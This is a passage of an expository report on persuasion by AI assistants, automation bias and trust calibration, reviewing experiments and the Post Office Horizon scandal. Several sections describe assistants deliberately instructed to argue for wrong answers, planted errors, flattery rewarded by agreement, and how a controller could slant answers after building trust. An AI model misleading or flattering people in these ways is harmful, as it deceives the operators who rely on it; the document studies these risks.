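Believing that an assistant can't be persuaded is different from believing that it is neutral. A good judge, for example, is neutral but open to persuasion. Someone who thinks a company hard-coded its chatbot's opinions might well suspect that the company has an interest in them, and still not bother to argue. The two beliefs may therefore need different remedies. Telling operators who controls an assistant could make them less confident that it is neutral without making arguing with it seem more worthwhile. Showing them that it will revise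 an answer when challenged might get them to argue, even if they still think it is neutral.

This reluctance to argue does not appear in every study. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants all knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and those who read the stronger partisan warning argued more than the control group. Ballot and colleagues asked participants how much they had silently argued back and found no significant difference between labels, though the average was slightly higher with the AI label. The topics may explain why the studies differ. Few people care much about when to exercise, whereas Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine, who probably cared enough to resist regardless of the source.

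In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with it. That fits Tomaino's finding, but participants guessed what their opponent was only after the debate, so how persuasive they found it could have influenced their guess.

### Whether the facts do the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) argue that AI persuades people mainly by giving them relevant evidence. They had an AI try to talk 1,290 Americans out of a conspiracy theory and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

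| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoned argument differed reliably from the original. In that version, the AI still told people the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In a separate experiment with 903 people, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the back-and-forth seems to add little. If Costello and colleagues are right, a person with the same evidence at hand should persuade about as well as the AI.

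Costello and colleagues treat the version that disclosed the AI's goal as a test of whether the AI has to appear neutral, but the test is weak. Their sample was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the entire effect. After adjusting for initial beliefs, they estimated that disclosure reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. A 28% loss like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found would have been about 3 points here, well within that range.

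People also learned less from the disclosure than they would from a partisan warning. They learned that the AI would argue for a conclusion, as a teacher or doctor might, but not that anyone stood to gain if they accepted the conclusion or that the AI favored people they opposed.

Costello and colleagues' data suggest that the source matters somewhat. They combined three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. People with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points more than a control group, so trust seems helpful but not necessary. Trust in AI includes trust in its competence, so these ratings are only a rough guide to perceived neutrality.

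Facts may persuade people partly because they trust the source. When an AI tells someone who doubts the Moon landings that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag, the claim counts against the conspiracy theory only if the person believes the AI. Few people would stop to check it, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at sensing falsehoods. Someone who distrusts the AI can reject all such claims. But people can judge other arguments for themselves, such as that faking the landings would have meant thousands of people keeping a secret for more than 50 years. Arguments like this may be one reason why so much of ChatGPT's influence survived the partisan warnings.

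An experiment could test why perceived neutrality matters by removing the facts from some conversations, warning people before others that the assistant is partisan, and doing both for the rest. If neutrality matters because it makes people accept facts, the warning should make the assistant only slightly less persuasive once the facts are gone. If the warning works by making people dislike the assistant or want to resist it, it should still make the assistant less persuasive without the facts.

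### How the results fit together

These findings are compatible because labelling something as AI is different from making people believe it is neutral. Gallegos, Boissin and their colleagues changed the label and found little or no effect on persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and changing what people believed about whose side it was on did have an effect. People learn from the label that they are dealing with an AI, but they infer its motives from their other beliefs about AI. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study apparently inferred unfavourable ones.

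The kind of doubt also matters, because only the warnings that named a direction of bias made an assistant noticeably less persuasive. A general warning about bias had almost no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, and the sunscreen disclaimer did no better. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article.

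Someone who knows which way a source leans can discount answers in that direction more than someone who knows only that the source might lean. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of a slant towards "yes" lowers an undecided operator's belief after a "yes" from 90% to 83%. If the slant is equally likely to go either way, belief falls only to 86%. A general warning about bias should therefore affect anyone who did not already allow for it, but the effect should be smaller and harder to detect than that of a warning that gives the direction.

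Suspicion may also reduce an assistant's influence more than extra confidence in its neutrality can increase it, because many people start out fairly trusting. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. Under the same assumptions, and if any slant would be towards "yes", suppose an operator thinks an assistant is 90% likely to be neutral. Their belief would rise by only 7 points if they became certain it was neutral, but would fall by 20 if they came to think the chance was 50%. On this view, people mostly assume neutrality without noticing until someone gives them a reason to stop.

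People who already distrust AI have more room to become trusting, so a convincing show of neutrality might have made the chatbot more persuasive to Ballot and colleagues' participants. One of the experiments on the misleading article came closest to testing this. It included a message meant to increase trust in AI, which had no effect on how much the article influenced people. But that message was about trust in general, and none of these experiments gave people a specific reason to think that an assistant had no stake in its answer.

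## Automation bias

The people in those experiments had an argument in front of them and some reason to think about it, but an operator can also go along with a machine without considering any argument. *Automation bias* is following a machine's recommendation, or missing something it did not flag, despite having better evidence available. Following a wrong recommendation is an *error of commission*, as when a referee signs a draft that says a worker resigned, though the transcript in the same file records a dismissal. Missing something the machine did not flag is an *error of omission*, as when the draft leaves out a doctor's note and the referee never opens the note.

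Neither error depends on what the operator believes about the machine's motives. A referee who suspects the agency wants denials can still sign a wrong draft when tired.

### Errors in the cockpit

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots. By the 1990s, many airliners had computers that monitored the aircraft's systems and told the crew what to do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in such cockpits, and attributed their errors to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of watching and checking. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights on which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. The article suggests that some may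 have doubted themselves more than they trusted the computer, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that they have missed something.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested automation bias in a laboratory. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended an action. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

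The aid still improved students' overall performance. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for students without it. On the other 12, they gave fewer than 6, compared with nearly 12. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the first group of events and about 6 fewer on the second. At the same response rates, it would have done more harm than good if it had been wrong about more than one event in five.

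The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough for people to catch them.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed errors of both omission and commission to attention. People with several jobs to do turn their attention away from whatever the machine is handling, so they miss events it fails to report. When it gives a wrong instruction, they may skip the check, or look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Both experts and beginners do this. Another of Skitka's experiments fits this account: explaining the two errors to students beforehand reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A forewarned operator can doubt a wrong instruction, but nothing on the screen marks an event that the aid has failed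 to announce. Adding a second crew member reduced neither error.

This account predates language models, and a referee does not have to fly an aircraft while reading a draft. But the referee does have other cases waiting, and Nevada's early estimate allowed a few minutes for each check, which is enough time to read the draft but probably not the file.

### Automation bias and sensible deference

A referee shows automation bias when they follow an assistant and leave better evidence unused. Following a machine is often the right thing to do. If the assistant rarely gets sums wrong, a referee who accepts its total for a worker's yearly wages without redoing the sum is deferring sensibly. A referee who rereads the testimony and accepts the reasons in the assistant's draft has been persuaded, which is also different from automation bias.

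An operator who conscientiously checks an assistant's recommendations may add little accuracy. Suppose an assistant recommends the right ruling in 850 of 1,000 cases. A referee who always follows it will be right 85% of the time. A second referee checks every case, corrects 40% of the assistant's 150 errors, and wrongly overrides 5% of its 850 correct answers. The second referee gains 60 correct rulings and loses 42.5, which raises accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, to 86.75%.

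In general, if the assistant is right with probability *a*, and the referee corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct answers, then:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Checking an assistant's answers gives better results than accepting them all only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The careful referee's ratio is 8, which is enough for an assistant that is right 85% of the time, where the threshold is about 5.7. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19, and the same referee would score 92.25% by checking and do better by accepting every answer. If every error matters equally, operators must get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as assistants improve, or their checking will lower accuracy.

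Professionals can rely too much on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

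The system's suggestion was correct for 70% of those 40 mammograms, so these rates give an overall accuracy of about 71% for the very experienced radiologists and 62% for the inexperienced ones. Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced group followed most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected a fifth of the right ones, so telling them to trust the system less might only have changed which mistakes they made.

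People can also defer too little. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of whether each statement was true, yet did worse than the AI alone. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it estimated a 95% chance that a statement was true.

### When someone else chooses the errors

The argument for deferring to the assistant relies on its average accuracy, which applies to a particular case only if nothing has singled that case out. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are claims against one employer, and the workers deserve to win them all. If the assistant's 150 errors fall at random, about 15 of these workers will get a wrong recommendation. The careful referee will correct 6 of those and wrongly override about 4 of the 85 correct recommendations, so about 13 workers will lose.

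Now suppose the employer gets the assistant to recommend denial in all 100 cases, and the assistant makes only 50 errors elsewhere. The assistant is still right 85% of the time, and the referee still corrects 40% of its errors and scores 86.75%. But 60 of the 100 workers lose, and nobody could detect the change from either accuracy figure.

An employer who could choose which cases went wrong could probably also choose errors that were hard to catch, such as leaving out a document that nobody read aloud at the hearing. If the referee caught only 10% of those errors, 90 workers would lose, but the referee's overall score would fall only to 83.75%. A system that wrongly denied all 100 of these workers and got the other 900 cases right would still meet Nevada's requirement that nine in ten rulings be correct.

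Deferring to the assistant could still be the referee's most accurate policy across all 1,000 cases, but it is a poor one for the 100 workers. To protect them, the referee would have to check the cases in which somebody has a motive and an opportunity to interfere, even if the assistant's general record is excellent. Trust calibration concerns how well people learn from such a record.

### Wrong advice from language models

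Cockpit aids issued short alerts, whereas a language model answers in fluent prose, often with reasons. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors would catch a language model's errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. The researchers gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half versions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

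Specialists scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases without them, they reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 29 points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

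The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Even someone who sensibly consults a good source will do worse when somebody corrupts it. But the physicians' results look like automation bias because they had other sources available and training that should have prompted them to use those sources.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. These students could tell that the AI had changed their answers, but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

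Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who might have done best not to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a language model nearly always got wrong, and gave some participants access to that model. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

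| Experiment | Declined, no money at stake: without AI / with AI | Declined, money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI answers live, on request | 36% / 6% | not tested |
| 1b: saved AI answers, on request | 44% / 3% | not tested |
| 2: participants also rate their confidence | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at every question | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

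With no money at stake, people with AI gave more answers but got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the second experiment, people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. When money was at stake, people who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, and accuracy with AI rose, for example from 11% to 16% in the third experiment.

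The drop in correct answers is the clearest sign of automation bias, because some people must have given up answers they knew or would have reached by themselves. The disappearance of "I don't know" is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That shows the delegation was a mistake, but participants may have had decent grounds for it. When the researchers tried leading models on the same questions, they were often right about all but the hardest one. Under the 10-cent rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above half, so someone who expected the AI to be right 60% of the time should never have declined to answer.

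The study therefore shows how readily people assume that an assistant knows the answer. It does not show that they ignore evidence against the assistant, because the participants had not already seen it fail. It also leaves open whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

In earlier work by Shaw and Nave, people were only slightly less likely to follow wrong AI advice than correct advice. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, the study's 1,372 participants accepted correct AI recommendations 92.7% of the time and incorrect ones 79.8% of the time.

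These experiments mostly concern errors of commission, because participants saw a wrong answer and could accept or reject it. Errors of omission may be the greater danger with a summary, because if it leaves out a document, the reader has no sentence about that document to check against the file.

### Limits of the idea

If automation bias comes from something special about machines, people should follow a wrong machine more readily than a wrong human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm. They treated both advisers much alike, which matches the small effects of AI labels on persuasion, but this does not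 show that they used the better evidence.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. Operators may follow advice that suits their prejudices and examine the rest, rather than accept whatever appears on the screen, and may then use the machine's advice as a respectable reason for a decision they already leaned towards. Such an operator could pass a test of general scepticism and still accept the errors that most harm a particular group.

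Experience with AI also seems to affect how often people follow its advice, though the relationship is not linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly either correct or incorrect, and could switch their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

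Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while a lot of knowledge helps them rely on it appropriately. This is plausible, but the experiment counted switches, not mistakes. A low rate of switching could mean that experienced people rejected only bad advice, or that they rejected good advice too. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had little to lose by taking advice. The 16% figure also rests on few people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an experience scale from 0 to 1.

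The AI had no consistent advantage over the human analyst in this experiment either. People switched more often for the human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the researchers said testing and training were still under way.

Studies of people at work have found less deference than laboratory experiments might suggest. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgment. Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. However, interviews are a weak test of automation bias, because officials who miss a problem that the tool failed to flag will not know they missed it.

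*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined what doctors wrote instead of asking them. In a trial of a chatbot called PreA, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But where the chatbot was right, a doctor who copied its assessment and a doctor who reached it independently would write similar notes. The trial suggests that ordinary use of PreA did not noticeably change doctors' decisions, but it cannot show how they would have responded to a planted error.

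### The Post Office and Horizon

An organisation's procedures can favour a computer's output over people's accounts, even when no individual is inattentive. The British Post Office's procedures did this with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon wrongly showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran it. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the defective software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) records that some people were held responsible for small sums, while others went to prison.

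On the surface, this is an error of commission on a national scale. When a subpostmaster insisted that no money was missing, that was evidence that the software might be wrong, and each similar complaint from another branch strengthened that evidence. The Post Office trusted Horizon's figures over all these complaints.

Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to a passage quoted by The Post Office Project. Employees who knew about the faults and let prosecutions go ahead were not showing automation bias, a term that better fits those who should have known but never asked.

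The term "automation bias" fits juries least well. Jurors who believed Horizon's figures may have been deferring sensibly, given what they had heard about the system. Figures from a computer seem neutral, but the assurance that these were accurate came from the organisation bringing the case, which had a stake in the verdict.

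## Trust calibration

*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's real accuracy. When an assistant recommends an answer, the operator can accept or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | The assistant is right | The assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts** | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
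| **The operator rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

A well-calibrated operator accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones.

Researchers have often measured trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by counting how often they agree with it, but neither measure can detect poor calibration. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 rulings, each of which grants or denies a claim, and 80 of them are right. Two referees each accept 80 drafts, and both say they trust the assistant about 80%. The first accepts all the right drafts and rejects all the wrong ones, while the second accepts 64 right drafts and 16 wrong ones. The second referee's trust matches the assistant's average accuracy, but only 68 of their rulings are correct (the 64 right drafts accepted and the 4 wrong ones rejected), compared with 80 if they had accepted every draft.

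*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, makes the same distinction between trust and reliance. People may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, or have to rely on one they distrust. The important skill is telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so much less is known about how well professionals do this.

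Even a count of the four outcomes can mislead. If a referee had already decided to deny a claim, signing a draft that also denies it does not show reliance on the assistant. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore describes a stricter scheme that accounts for the person's first answer and defines overreliance as switching from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

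Two well-known findings about reliance on machines seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast business students' success from information in their applications. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Participants then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or their own. Across five studies of this kind, people who had seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion* and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

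Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound too low. Participants gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

One difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the model if they had not yet seen it perform. Another difference is that most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were choosing between the model and their own judgment, which people are attached to. Appreciation of the algorithm also weakened in Logg and colleagues' experiments when people had to choose between its estimate and their own.

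Trust in AI also depends on the task. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (0.21 SD), which varied with the setting and was changing rapidly.

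Trust is well calibrated when people rely on advice as much as its accuracy warrants. Aversion and appreciation describe whether people rely on a machine less or more than on a person, so neither is necessarily poor calibration. The 163-pound estimate was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved much more weight than any one person's guess. Both of Logg and colleagues' groups gave it too little weight, but the group that thought it came from an algorithm was closer to the right amount. In another of their experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

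### ChatGPT, peers and experts

When people cannot check an adviser's accuracy, they may rely on its reputation. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students at Osaka University read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated how much of each a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student and could revise their own, but they did not see the true figures during the task.

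On a scale where 100 means no error, ChatGPT's advice scored 72.1, peers' advice 71.9, and the students' own first estimates 70.8. Because the three were about equally accurate, the appropriate weight for either kind of advice was about 0.5 if the errors were unrelated. The students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and their peers' advice only 0.33. By that standard, they relied a little too much on ChatGPT and much too little on each other.

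In further sessions in 2025, new students gave linguists a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT 0.51 and peers 0.32. The linguists' advice scored only 69.2, though the researchers had paid the students, but not the linguists, for accuracy. ChatGPT's weight was lower than in the first experiment, although its advice was about as accurate. Fu and Hanaki suspect that opinions of AI detection had changed in the meantime. The weights seem to reflect students' opinions of each kind of adviser more than the quality of its advice.

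### Learning from an assistant's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do better by learning from an assistant's record. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

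The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth conversation, every assistant argued against the participant's first answer. The groups therefore faced a similar final test, so differences between them should reflect what they had learned from the first four. Some participants received feedback in the form of the correct answer after each conversation.

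The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant was confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

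With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The last row shows a higher rate for the unhelpful assistant, 48% against 38%, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

Even with feedback, people did not learn as much as they could have. An assistant that always picks the wrong one of two answers is as informative as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of unsure participants followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance, so the assistant was still persuading some of them. Afterwards, participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their stated trust would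 have been a poor measure of how much they relied on it.

Participants in the third experiment were on average 95% sure of their answer to the final question, and they were right, but the assistant then argued for the wrong answer. Among those whose feedback had shown that the assistant was usually right, 67% followed it and gave up a correct belief. Only 38% of people with the same helpful assistant but no feedback did so, so confirming the assistant's good record seems to have made people easier to mislead. A controller who wanted to slant one important answer would therefore benefit from letting the operator verify many honest ones first.

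The third experiment also tested one-line hints, in which the AI named an answer without giving reasons. With feedback, 25% of people followed the final hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People apparently learned whether the source was reliable even without conversing with it. Conversation made the AI more persuasive overall, with 42% of people adopting its final answer, compared with 17% after a hint.

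### Judging an assistant without feedback

An operator who never sees the correct answers can still notice how often the assistant agrees with them. Suppose the operator is right with probability *p*, the assistant is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. On questions with two possible answers:

chance of agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

On yes-or-no questions, an operator who is right 80% of the time will agree 74% of the time with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with one that guesses. Over many questions, the operator could tell the two assistants apart by how often they agree. But an operator who is right only half the time will agree with any assistant half the time, and so learns nothing from agreement.

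Jones and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. Every assistant agreed with two of the participant's answers, so participants could identify an unhelpful assistant only by the quality of its arguments. Operators who know their subject well could probably learn more without feedback than these participants did. However, judging an assistant by agreement rewards flattery, because an assistant that always agrees will look better than one that is right 90% of the time.

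Participants sometimes recognised bad arguments. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them, 84% adopted its answer if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. But participants who received no feedback and had resisted an unhelpful assistant's false claims did not become more sceptical of it by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

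Participants' confidence in their first answer gave them only limited protection against false arguments from the AI. Across all four experiments, when participants were 50% confident, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as for the truth. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

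Feedback also failed to show people why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead, but participants rated honest errors about as likely (5.7 out of 7 on average) as instructions to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Operators in the same position might sensibly rely on the assistant less without suspecting that a controller has an interest in their decision. The cause of the errors matters because an assistant that is ignorant of one subject may be trustworthy on another, whereas a slanted one may be accurate except where its controller has something to gain.

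### Comparing AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers called both "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI correctly identified it afterwards. Everyone received feedback, and across all five conversations, people's final answers matched the advisor's 83% of the time with the AI and 65% with a human.

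This gap reflects more than trust. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it probably argued better. The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned. Even when the assigned answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The gap might be smaller if the human advisers knew the subject.

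When an AI adviser disagreed with people in their first conversation, before it had any track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. In the fifth conversation, they adopted a helpful AI's answer 90% of the time, which was not significantly more often. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it when they see mistakes rather than gain it through good experience.

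The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The assistant was right in most of the first conversations but in only half of the final ones, which made the final ones harder to win. When the researchers compared the final conversations with first conversations in which the assistant was also right half the time, a helpful record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. A good record probably builds some trust, but trust has little room to grow when people start out so trusting.

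The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. None of the four experiments paid people for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Operators with more at stake might check more carefully. Over months of use, operators might also learn an assistant's weaknesses or get used to accepting what it writes. Quiz questions give people little reason to defend their first answer, so the results may not carry over to political beliefs. The instructions in the first experiment also warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, an advantage that many operators don't have.

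### Detail and expressed confidence

Without feedback, people may judge an answer by how detailed and confident it sounds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. Some responses gave one source and one key fact, while others gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Each response had a hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly") tone.

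Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 13.2 after emphatic ones and 15.6 after plain ones. Extra detail increased the shift by about 3.7 points. Detailed responses and plain ones also made people more likely to change sides, but emphatic ones did not reliably do so. An assistant that sounds too certain may put people off, and the plain, detailed prose that most assistants already use seems to be the most persuasive.

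The AI was always right about the factual claims, although the researchers did not tell participants this. Participants were right 63% of the time before reading its responses and 80% afterwards. Most of the remaining errors came from relying on the AI too little, though participants also misread which side it was on in about 10% of all responses. Because the AI's accuracy never varied, the study shows that wording alone can change how much people rely on an AI, but it cannot show whether people can tell good responses from bad ones.

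Operators can reasonably pay attention to an assistant's hedges and sources if these cues carry information. A doctor who says "I'm not sure" is probably more likely to be wrong than one who doesn't, and two good sources are better evidence than one. Some interface designers try to make an assistant's expressed confidence match its accuracy. But a controller could have the assistant give plain, detailed reasons for the answer the controller prefers and hedge the alternative. An operator who had learned to trust well-supported answers would then be easier to steer.

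### Where feedback is missing

Participants in Jones and colleagues' study calibrated their trust only when they promptly learned the right answer, and operators often do not learn it promptly. The researchers point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and that many other things affect whether a business decision succeeds. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a definitive answer. Someone who asks an assistant whether a tax cut would help the economy cannot check the answer later, because even if the government passes the cut, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

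Intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty. If an assistant predicts that a neighbouring state will attack, the government reinforces the border, and no attack comes, the prediction may have been wrong or the reinforcements may have deterred the attack. The truth may also stay secret for decades, long after the analyst has stopped using that assistant.

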